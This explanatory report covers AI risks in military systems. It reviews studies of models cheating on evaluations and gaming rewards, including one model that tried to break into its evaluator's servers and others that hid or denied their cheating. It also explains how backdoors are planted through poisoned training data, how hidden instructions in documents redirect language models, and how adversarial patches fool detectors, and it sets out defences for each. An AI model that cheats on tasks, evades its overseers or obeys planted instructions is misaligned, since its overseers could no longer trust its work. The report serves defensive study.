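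The spread between models is too wide to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. None of the published examples is military, and a rate measured in 25 chosen scenarios can't be assumed to hold in daily work, which may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. For defence buyers, a brand name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and "Gemini" is one of the three names on the Department of Defense's portal.

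The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by asking them to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking machines outside the exercise. More capable models did not cheat more, which AISI attributes to differences in training. In one test, AISI had mistakenly set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own testing systems, and failed only because AISI had built them securely. AISI names military decision-making as a field in which unintended actions could have very serious consequences.

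The amount of cheating found depends on how it is detected. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one set of cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis, who works for the security firm Dreadnode, had 22 models attempt 23 such tasks and audited every run. When the models were not instructed against cheating, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved it. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only passes without cheating. The 0.3% and 37.1% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all logs and the second is a share of successes. NIST warns that its detection tool may miss cases.

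*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving. Software classified 17.2% of the reports as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. Destructive actions aren't necessarily more common than reward hacking, because people notice a deleted folder at once but may never find out that an agent faked a test.

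### Limiting what the system can do

The simplest remedy is a hard constraint, which removes an action from the system's reach instead of penalising it. With a penalty of 2 points an hour, an agent will still take the server offline if doing so earns more than 2 points an hour. If its account has no permission to shut down servers, it can't do so, whatever the score. Designers first list the actions that no reward would justify, then block them with software or hardware that the system cannot change, and finally try to defeat the block themselves.

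Telling a system not to do something is a much weaker safeguard than AISI's secure servers, which worked because they did not depend on the model's cooperation. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, then gave them a harsher instruction that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large improvement for a few lines of text. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the harsher wording, and four cheated more when told not to. The models also changed their methods, searching the web less and probing the system that ran the test more.

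Even an enforced constraint covers only what its designers listed, and it can block actions that are sometimes right. Disconnecting an infected server is a standard way to stop malware from spreading. An agent forbidden from doing this will have to wait for a person, who may not be available.

A penalty on change tries to avoid the need for a list. Designers subtract something from the reward for every difference that the system makes to its surroundings:

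*R*′ = *R* − λ*d*(*s*, *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the state of the world at the start, *s* is its present state, *d* measures the distance between them, and λ is the penalty for each unit of change. Suppose 200 people use the server, and *d* counts the programs, accounts and machines that differ from their starting state. Let λ be 0.1. Patching changes one program and now earns 22.9. Locking out every user changes 200 accounts and earns 24 − 20 = 4, and taking the server offline does about as badly. The penalty therefore discourages both actions without the designers having to foresee either. But switching off the scanner changes only one program, so it earns 23.9 and still beats patching. A penalty on change helps against side effects, but it does little against a hack that leaves the surroundings as they were.

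The value of λ also has to be right. In this example, if λ were below about 0.005, the lockout would still score higher than patching. If an undefended server scored 15 points a day, a λ above 8 would make doing nothing the highest-scoring option.

Amodei and colleagues describe a more basic fault in the formula. It penalises all change, whoever causes it, so a system would have an incentive to stop people from altering anything. An agent trained this way might prevent users from saving files. A better version compares the present state with the state that would have resulted had the system done nothing. But "doing nothing" needs a careful definition, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box will drop it, and a drone that stops flying will crash. If designers have a dull but safe policy, such as circling at a fixed height, they can use that as the baseline instead.

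How the designers measure distance from the baseline matters as much as which baseline they choose. A measure that counts every machine equally would penalise shutting down a printer as much as shutting down a missile-warning terminal. Weapons are especially difficult because their purpose is to destroy something. The penalty has to exempt the intended damage and count the rest, so the designers must list the objects the weapon may destroy, even though they hoped to avoid writing such a list.

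Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising a system's influence, so that it avoids positions from which it could easily do harm. Their cleaning robot, for example, would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One measure of influence, empowerment, captures how precisely a system's actions determine what happens next, but not how important the effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds just one bit of empowerment because it has only two settings. Denying an agent access to systems its task does not require is a cruder way to limit its influence, but one that administrators already know how to use.

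### Measuring success in more than one way

Penalties on change do not stop an agent from gaming its score, so designers also need scores that are harder to game. One way is to use several measures that fail for different reasons. For the server, these could be the scanner's reports, a test account that tries to log in every hour, and a harmless file that the scanner should flag. Designers put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and use the lowest as the reward. Patching then earns 23/24, or about 0.96. Locking out the users earns 0 because the test account can't log in, and so does switching off the scanner, because nothing flags the file. An average would let a gain on one measure make up for a complete failure on another.

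The measures have to be independent for this to work. If all three results pass through one log file that the agent can edit, it can fake them all with a single change. A camera at a right angle to the first, or a pressure sensor in the fingers, might have exposed the robot hand, but a second camera beside the first would not have. Independent measures are still proxies, and they add to the cost of each training run. In combat there may be only one source of information about a strike's effects, such as video from the drone that carried it out.

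People can also look for loopholes before training starts. For each part of the score, they think of the easiest way to raise it without doing the job, try it by hand in the simulator, and compare the result with the score for doing the job properly. If the cheat scores higher, the designers change the reward and search again. This takes little effort compared with training. Someone who had played CoastRunners purely for points might well have found the circling trick in an afternoon.

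This method is limited by what people can imagine, and a training run may try millions of actions that nobody would think of. AISI's staff did not know that they had set an impossible task, so they had no reason to ask what a model would do when it could not succeed honestly. Developers can also plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a set of programming tasks with built-in cheats that software can detect, so no person or other model has to judge whether an agent cheated. Efroni uses the tasks to study whether a warning prevents cheats that it does not mention. Planted loopholes show how readily a model cheats when it has the chance, but not whether the designers have left other loopholes by accident.

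Some loopholes will remain after all of this, so the last remedy is a check on success that is not used in training. A technician might inspect a few servers at random each week, and the designers would keep the findings out of the reward. If the training score rises while the inspection results get worse, the system has probably learned to raise the score without doing the work. For a targeting system, people who had no part in its development could similarly survey on the ground what it hit.

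Asking a system whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning sometimes reveals it. MIRI quotes an OpenAI model that, during training, worked out how to return a false success and added "Let's hack". But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway.

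A separate check is useful only while the system is not trained on it. If developers keep adjusting the system until it passes, they are indirectly training it on the check, and they need a new one. Similarly, Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

When agents work in groups, catching a cheat may also come too late to stop it spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. These results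 suggest that when a check catches a cheat, developers should delete it from the shared record before other agents can read it. Vaid's agents were not doing military work, but this remedy is easy enough to try anywhere.

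## Training data and performance in unfamiliar conditions

Even with a well-chosen objective, a system learns how to meet it only from the examples in its training data. If those examples come from summer and the fighting starts in winter, the system may perform far worse than its test scores suggest. Such a change in conditions is called distribution shift, and a system that performs badly under it is called brittle.

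### Why accuracy collapses

Training teaches an image recogniser to use any feature that helps distinguish the labels, even one that isn't part of the object. Suppose most training pictures of missile launchers show them on sand, and most pictures of trucks show them on roads. The background then predicts the label about as well as the vehicle's shape does, and nothing in the training procedure favours the shape. The recogniser will do well on new pictures from the same places. Once snow covers the sand and the roads, the background no longer helps, and the snow may also hide part of the vehicle.

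*Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example in which several conditions change at once. An intelligence service wants software that can find the camps of an invading Russian army. It trains the software on pictures of Russian exercises in the same region because it is confident that the army will bring the same units and equipment. But the exercises took place in winter, when the trees were bare, and the invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are well camouflaged. The software may be no help with targeting, even though the service was right about the equipment.

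Other changes are slow. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of scientific advice to the US Air Force, mentions dirt on sensors and gradual changes in the landscape, and says that even updating a sensor's software can alter the data. Accuracy declines even though no single picture looks odd.

The military significance of an object can change even when its appearance does not. Kuntz describes a recogniser that distinguishes tanks, military trucks and school buses, and an enemy that starts moving its troops in school buses. The label "school bus" is still correct, but a commander who takes it to mean "civilian" is now wrong. Similarly, software that is excellent at finding Russian-made tanks is of limited use on a battlefield where both sides drive them.

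### A worked example: snow

Suppose a recogniser is right about 92% of vehicles on dry ground and 40% in snow. Its overall accuracy depends on *s*, the share of pictures that show snow:

overall accuracy = 92% × (1 − *s*) + 40% × *s*

Software that scores 92% on pictures without snow and 40% on pictures with snow would score 86.8% (82.8% + 4%) on a test where 10% of the pictures show snow. In a winter deployment where 70% of the pictures show snow, the same software would score 55.6% (27.6% + 28%), only because the mix of pictures is different.

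An overall accuracy figure can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product, for example when comparing this recogniser (A) with a rival (B) that is right 84% of the time in both conditions.

| Recogniser | Dry ground | Snow | Test, 10% snow | Winter, 70% snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 40% | 86.8% | 55.6% |
| B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A scores almost three points higher than B on the test, but B scores 28 points higher in winter. B is better whenever more than about 15% of the pictures show snow. A buyer who saw only the test result could not know this. With separate figures for dry ground and snow, the buyer could estimate the accuracy for any season.

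A system may also perform worse in snow at night than its separate results for snow and for night suggest. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three sensors, and day or night make 120 combinations, and testers will rarely have enough pictures to measure them all. They can at least report results for the combinations the unit expects to meet and list the ones nobody has tested.

### Why confidence does not fall with accuracy

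An operator would have some warning of a collapse if the software's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Often it doesn't, because of the way a recogniser calculates confidence. The network gives a raw score *z* to each label it knows, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in label *k* = e^*z*ₖ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + … + e^*z*ₙ)

If a picture scores 4 for "tank", 1.5 for "truck" and 0 for "bus", the formula gives "tank" 91%. Another picture that fits all three labels badly, scoring 1, −1.5 and −3, also gets 91% for "tank", because only the gaps between the scores matter. Confidence therefore shows how much better one label fits than the others, but not whether the picture resembles anything in the training data.

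A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. Calibration also depends on the mixture of conditions. If recogniser A reported 86.8% confidence for every picture, it would be perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole but overconfident by 47 percentage points in snow.

In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic imagines a model that labels a Soviet-designed T-72 tank as hostile with 89% confidence, although a coalition partner is driving it. The tank closely matches the enemy tanks in the training data. If the data contain no friendly T-72s, the model's high confidence is not evidence of whose tank it is.

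### What armed forces have measured

The best-known military case is a test of an experimental target recogniser, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the software's accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data but thought the Air Force should continue with the technology.

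Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times repeated these figures in 2026 as the software's accuracy "in real conditions". His 25% was a rough spoken estimate, and he did not say how many pictures it came from. Since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the figures don't show which change lowered the accuracy. They are good evidence that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

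*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting, gives a 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and the analysts identified 84%. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings. Both percentages are averages over unstated conditions, so they have the same weakness as the 86.8% in the snow example. They also don't measure speed, which is Maven's main advantage.

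In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recalls that the Maven software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. ARI traces the problem to training data from the US war in Afghanistan. American staff collected new satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find Russian equipment. Retraining can evidently repair a brittle system quickly, but in this case the column provided plenty of examples to train on. Manson gives no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining.

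No later comparison of Maven with human analysts seems to be public. The official figures from the war with Iran cover targets and users but not mistakes. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the US military's new autonomous drones. Algorithms trained on a large collection of images from the Indo-Pacific could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but engineers found it hard to fit them to many different drones. Image recognition has improved since 2021, so the older percentages should not be read as describing current software.

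### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

In the snow example, the software becomes bad at its task. A system can also stay skilful in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) illustrates this with an agent trained to cross obstacle courses to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it every time. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

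The objective was correct, since the agent was meant to get the coin. But "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same result on every training course, so no reward could favour one over the other. Tests did not reveal the problem until someone moved the coin.

CNAS suggests a military counterpart, a system that learns to pursue tactical success without regard for escalation. Whether this would be goal misgeneralisation depends on the reward. If the designers never penalised escalation, they wrote a bad objective. It could be goal misgeneralisation if they trained planning software in simulated battles with a heavy penalty for widening the war, but the simulated enemy never retaliated outside the battlefield. The penalty would then never apply. Software that learned to "win the battle" would earn the same reward as software that learned to "win the battle without widening the war", and training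 could produce either. The difference would appear only in a real crisis. The case is hypothetical, as CNAS does not report a military system that has behaved this way.

CNAS warns that making such a system more capable can make matters worse. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will get better at finding them. More training data of the same kind won't help either. Developers need examples in which the intended goal and the learned one lead to different actions, such as courses with the coin on the left, or simulated enemies that do retaliate. To create them, developers first have to guess what wrong goal the system might have learned.

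### Preparing for the conditions in advance

Developers should begin by writing down the operating envelope. For the Air Force recogniser, it might have been "this sensor, an oblique angle, one missile", which would have made it clear that the later data fell outside it. ARI points out that the envelope gets harder to describe as the number of variables grows, and that a system can leave it without anyone noticing. The description should therefore list conditions that a unit can check, such as the sensor model, the viewing angle and whether there is snow on the ground, rather than use a vague phrase like "normal conditions".

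AI may be safer when it is used only in a narrow range of conditions. Manson reports an argument that in a war with China, the US might declare a section of sea a war zone and give civilian ships time to leave. Software that could detect a ship but not identify it could then be good enough. This depends on every fishing boat having received the warning and left, and the same software would be unacceptable in a city.

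Developers collect data from the full range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. This is difficult for armed forces because combat is rare and the enemy does not cooperate with data collection. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that the data depend on where sensors are and what the enemy wants them to detect. Defense One notes that driverless-car researchers can simply collect more data, while a military may have a huge number of overhead images and almost none from other angles.

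Developers increasingly fill gaps in their training data with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. These can show a missile from any angle, but artificial snow has only the properties its makers thought to include, so the final test must still take place in real snow. Kuntz recommends combining several kinds of sensor. A vehicle that looks like a Russian tank, contains the same metals and gives off the same heat is probably one, and a change that distorts one sensor's reading may not affect the others. She thinks combining sensors is likely to help, though nobody has yet shown systematically how well it works in war.

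Developers then need to hold out whole conditions for testing. They usually set aside a random tenth or so of the pictures, so if the collection includes snow, both the training and test sets will contain it, often in nearly identical frames from the same video. The test then measures performance in familiar snow. To find out how the system copes with a new condition, developers remove all the snow pictures, train on the rest and test on the snow. They repeat this with each region, sensor and season. If accuracy falls from 92% to 85% each time, they have some reason to expect a modest drop in untried conditions. If it falls to 40%, they have reason to keep the system's operating envelope narrow.

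The Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) also calls for testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. This method is limited because developers can withhold from training only the conditions they have pictures of.

### When the conditions are unfamiliar anyway

Some systems will meet conditions outside their envelope whatever their developers do. Calibrating their confidence is a partial remedy. Engineers compare the system's confidence with its accuracy on new pictures, then use the comparison to choose a number by which to divide all the raw scores. Dividing by 2 would lower the 91% in the tank example to 70%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not improve, but the operator sees a more realistic confidence figure.

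However, the right divisor for dry ground may be quite wrong for snow. Ruzic wants displays to show the calibration error next to the confidence, for example "92% confident" with an error of 15 points either way. He also wants them to show the date when someone last checked the training data against current conditions. That date may be more useful than the calibration error. The Air Force recogniser's confidence differed from its accuracy by some 65 points, and a margin of error measured with the original sensor could have been badly misleading.

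Engineers can also add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. One common design compares the network's internal numbers for a new picture with those for the training pictures, and flags the new picture if the difference is too large. Another uses several separately trained networks and flags pictures on which they disagree. According to the National Academies, AI models cannot detect unfamiliar inputs robustly.

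Even a fairly good detector has mixed results. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of snow pictures and wrongly flags 5% of dry ones, and an analyst takes over the flagged pictures. Of 1,000 winter pictures, 700 show snow, so the analyst receives 560 of those and 15 dry ones. Recogniser A keeps the other 425, of which 140 show snow, and gets about 75% of them right, assuming the missed snow pictures are no easier than other snow pictures. That is better than 55.6% but well below 92%, and the analyst now has to handle more than half the pictures.

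A detector of this kind is also unlikely to catch the troops in school buses, because a picture of a school bus is familiar. For slow changes, it makes more sense to examine many pictures together. Kuntz notes that businesses measure how much their current data differ from the training data and use the result to decide when to retrain. Some replace their oldest data at a fixed rate. Armed forces could copy both practices, but if a unit replaces its summer pictures every winter, its system will probably perform poorly the next summer.

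Finally, developers have to choose what the system does when it is outside its envelope or the detector raises a flag. For software that searches images, the obvious fallback is to give no label and pass the picture to a person. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator, whatever the conditions.

This is much harder to arrange when the operator is out of contact. Daniels advises US forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. A drone that turns back whenever it sees snow would be safe for civilians but useless in a winter war. An enemy who learned what triggers the fallback could set it off on purpose. In missile defence, holding fire may itself be dangerous. No fallback suits every weapon, and for some tasks none is safe enough, which is a reason not to use the system for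 those tasks.

### Whether anyone can predict accuracy in war

Kuntz argues that the Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate its AI will be in war. Some programmes have excellent measures, she writes, but she sees no sign of any that work across the department. A soldier needs to know whether a recognition system will identify enemy tanks, and only enemy tanks, in a particular battle. Commanders and presidents face a harder question because they must decide before the battle, when nobody can fully specify its conditions. Without knowing how accurate the AI will be, they can't judge whether an attack would work or comply with the law of war.

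She wants the US to build large networks that find targets and assign weapons to them, possibly firing without a person approving each shot, because she doubts that American forces could otherwise reach Taiwan or eastern Europe in time to stop an invasion. She also opposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But she would keep AI out of the targeting networks until the tools exist, and would have the defence secretary approve each sensitive use before an operation. To get the tools built, she proposes a contest lasting a few years between selected combat commands and the department's AI office, after which the secretary would choose the better set of tools.

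Her evidence is mainly that outsiders can see no such tools, and the department may have some that it keeps secret. But events since her report support her. An article in War on the Rocks said that in May 2026 the department raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluation. The article also criticised a 30-day deployment deadline, which leaves little time to find out where a model fails.

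A more serious doubt is whether the tools she wants are possible. Anyone who has accuracy figures for each condition and a forecast of the conditions can easily do the calculation in the snow example. But enemy behaviour cannot be forecast as the weather can, and some conditions have never been tested. In those cases, a prediction tool could only report that the accuracy is unknown, though that would still be more useful to a commander than an average of 86.8%.

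## Securing the system against an enemy

The hardest conditions to forecast are those an enemy creates on purpose. An enemy can interfere with a machine-learning system at any point from data collection to use in the field, and the system's owner may mistake the effects for an ordinary fault or not notice them.

| Point of attack | What an opponent could do | What the owner might notice | Main defences |
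|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or alter examples | Often nothing until a trigger appears | Records of where data came from, scans of the finished model |
| Stored model | Copy it | Unusual file transfers or floods of queries | Encryption, limits on access and queries |
| Sensors | Place a pattern on or near an object | One sensor detects an object that another misses | Training against attacks, other kinds of sensor |
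| Documents | Hide instructions in text that a language model reads | Actions that no user requested | Few permissions, human approval |
| Host computer | Break in and change the data, model or output | Altered files, unfamiliar log-ins | Ordinary cybersecurity |

### How a backdoor gets in, and why tests miss it

Crude data poisoning, such as swapping labels at random, makes a model worse in general, so its developers will probably see the damage in their test scores. A backdoor does not lower these scores, because the model works normally unless a picture contains a trigger, such as a painted mark. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds training pictures in which the trigger always appears with the answer the attacker wants. The trigger predicts the label perfectly, so the model learns to rely on it. According to the National Academies, attackers can do this without changing any labels,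 so a person who checks the labels may find them all correct.

A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on 10,000 test pictures if the mark appears in none of them, and a million more pictures of the same kind would not expose the backdoor. Testers can't try every possible trigger either. A 4-by-4 square of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and fits into a 200-by-200-pixel picture in 38,809 places, which makes about 2.5 billion combinations for a single picture. Real triggers may also be larger, coloured or faint.

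*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that detects intruders on a network. An attacker who had poisoned the software's training data could put the trigger in their own traffic and get past it every time. Developers are exposed to this attack because they rely on public datasets and models that other people trained, and no single organisation can check all of them.

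An enemy may not need access to any files to corrupt a model's training data. American contractors retrained Maven overnight on satellite pictures of Russian columns, and an enemy who expects this can arrange what the satellites will photograph. The National Academies describe this as a trade-off, since retraining on field data keeps a model current but also lets an opponent gradually shift the model's behaviour.

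### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it met the phrase, then produced gibberish.

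The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters. One earlier study had assumed 0.1%, about 600 times as much. Souly and colleagues also gave a finished chatbot further training and poisoned some of the examples so that it would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

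A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to spot, and a subtler one might take more documents. The largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, so their results don't show how hard it would be to get 250 documents past a developer's filters. But the experiment shows that a huge quantity of clean text in the training set gives little protection. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors, though slowly and at uneven rates.

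### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even help an attacker. In one experiment they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that they had marked with a white patch and labelled "7". The classifier also saw 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier called only 9.8% of them 7s. They repeated the training with 9,000 extra pictures of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch, and the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never called a digit without the patch a 7.

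Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In a stripped-down version, let *a* be how strongly the model connects the unwanted answer with the task (here, digits from 0 to 4) and *b* how strongly it connects that answer with the trigger:

- Poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger, so they require only that *a* + *b* = 1.
- Clean examples contain the task without the trigger, so they require that *a* = 0.

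When trained only on poisoned data, the model can put most of the weight on *a* and learn little about the trigger. Adding clean data forces *a* to 0 and leaves *b*, the weight on the trigger, at 1, which gives the model a backdoor.

The effect also occurs in language models, where the poisoned data can look harmless. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

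A cautious defence buyer might train a trial model on a contractor's pictures, find nothing wrong, and then add its own clean pictures of the same vehicles, which would supply the contrast the backdoor needed. Testing a model trained on the final mixture makes more sense, although testers would still have to find the trigger. The experiments used small language models, and the effect required both a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that closely resembled them. The results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who weakened a backdoor by training the model on clean text after it had learned the backdoor.

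### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Buyers often can't see the training data, so they have to examine the model itself. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of doing this. Reese and colleagues report two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick, but in large models the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model switch to a suspicious answer. It can use the weights to choose which change to try next, instead of testing billions of patterns one by one. It takes much more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

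A Microsoft scanner that reconstructs backdoor triggers found 36 of 41 backdoored language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The backdoors all produced a fixed output, which makes them easier to find, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on a set of 13 about one time in 18.

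Some models have weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. For instance, an enemy could exploit a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues found that their methods could also help detect such flaws. But they regard large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. It is also not yet possible to be certain that a backdoor has been completely removed.

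Agents need a different kind of test because they may do harm through their actions rather than their text. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that makes a hidden call to one of its tools when a trigger is present, but gives the user the same reply either way. Testers who read only the replies would miss the backdoor, so testers need a complete log of the agent's actions, kept where the agent can't edit it.

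### Theft of the model

An enemy might copy a model from a server or from a drone that has crashed behind the front line. Copying doesn't change the original, so the owner may never find out. Someone who can only send the model queries can still train an imitation on its answers.

A stolen copy of a model lets an enemy test camouflage in private until something works. An imitation of the model may also be good enough, because an attack that fools one model often fools another. The National Academies also warn of inversion attacks, in which repeated queries reveal some of the training data. The data may be secret, and they show an enemy which conditions the model wasn't trained on.

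Encryption protects a model on a server fairly well, but it is less help on a drone because the drone has to carry both the encrypted model and the means of decrypting it. Developers would be wise to assume that an enemy will eventually obtain any model that flies over enemy territory, and to test it on that basis.

### Adversarial inputs to sensors

An adversarial input exploits the way a recogniser adds up evidence. Suppose a simple recogniser compares "tank" with "truck" by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the "tank" weight and the "truck" weight for pixel *i*. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the largest possible fall in the tank's lead is:

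fall in lead = ε × (|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … + |*d*ₙ|)

With 100,000 pixels, differences of 0.002 each, and changes of 2% of the brightness range, the lead falls by 0.02 × 0.002 × 100,000 = 4. If "tank" was ahead by 2.5, it is now behind by 1.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the lead by only about 0.01, because its effects mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way. A recogniser that copes well with dirt and bad weather may therefore still fail against a deliberate pattern.

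An enemy in the field can't edit the images a detector receives, so it has to change the physical scene. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patterns designed to hide cars from software that searches aerial pictures. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score by up to 86%. Outdoors, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better, cutting the score by roughly 66% to 80%. Simulation can therefore lead attackers to choose the wrong design and defenders to prepare for it. The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew everything about an old and widely studied detector.

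The usual defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data with the right labels, and retrain the model. The National Academies found that this tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not stop new kinds of attack.

A more ambitious defence is certified robustness, which gives a mathematical guarantee against some attacks. One version makes 200 copies of a picture that is 200 pixels wide. Each copy shows a different vertical strip 20 pixels wide, with strips at the edge wrapping round, and hides the rest. The model labels every copy, and the majority label becomes the answer. A patch 30 pixels wide can appear in at most 49 copies. If the vote without the patch is 150 for "tank" and 50 for "truck", the patch can at most change it to 101 to 99, so the answer is still "tank". The guarantee covers only patches up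 to the chosen size, and the model must label 200 copies to produce one answer. The National Academies consider such methods promising, though the early ones were slow and less accurate.

### Hostile instructions in documents

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it is asked to read as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates an order from a quotation. If an analyst asks for a summary of captured papers, and one paper contains an instruction to leave out a certain unit, the model may leave that unit out, and the summary will look normal. An agent can do more damage because it might send a file or change a setting.

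This attack requires no access to the model or its training data, only instructions hidden in a document that the model will probably read. Developers train models to ignore such instructions and use filters to look for them, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. An agent that reads outside documents should have no way to send messages or delete files, and a person should approve any important step. Analysts can also check a sample of the model's summaries against the original documents.

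Armed forces are now planning to use AI agents for work in which much of the text the agents read comes from opponents. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the US Army's Project Griffin, which is meant to read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. An intruder can often choose some of the text in network records, such as file names. An Army official quoted by Lawrence wants help securing the agents, because "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

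### Breaking into the host computer

An intruder who controls the computer can attack the system without these techniques. They can replace the model, lower the score at which it raises an alarm, or change its answers before they reach the screen. They can also alter the test data to leave out the situation in which the system would fail. The National Academies consider this kind of access the most likely route to an attack on AI and note that ordinary software threats often matter more than the new ones.

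In 2023, the National Academies recommended that the US Air Force apply "zero trust" to all its AI systems. Under this approach, even users and programs already inside the network must prove their identity repeatedly, and they get access only to what their tasks require. At the time, the Department of Defense was applying zero trust only to its general office and business systems. Separating the network that holds training data from the one used in operations also limits how far an intruder can go, although it slows retraining.

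### What defence research has achieved

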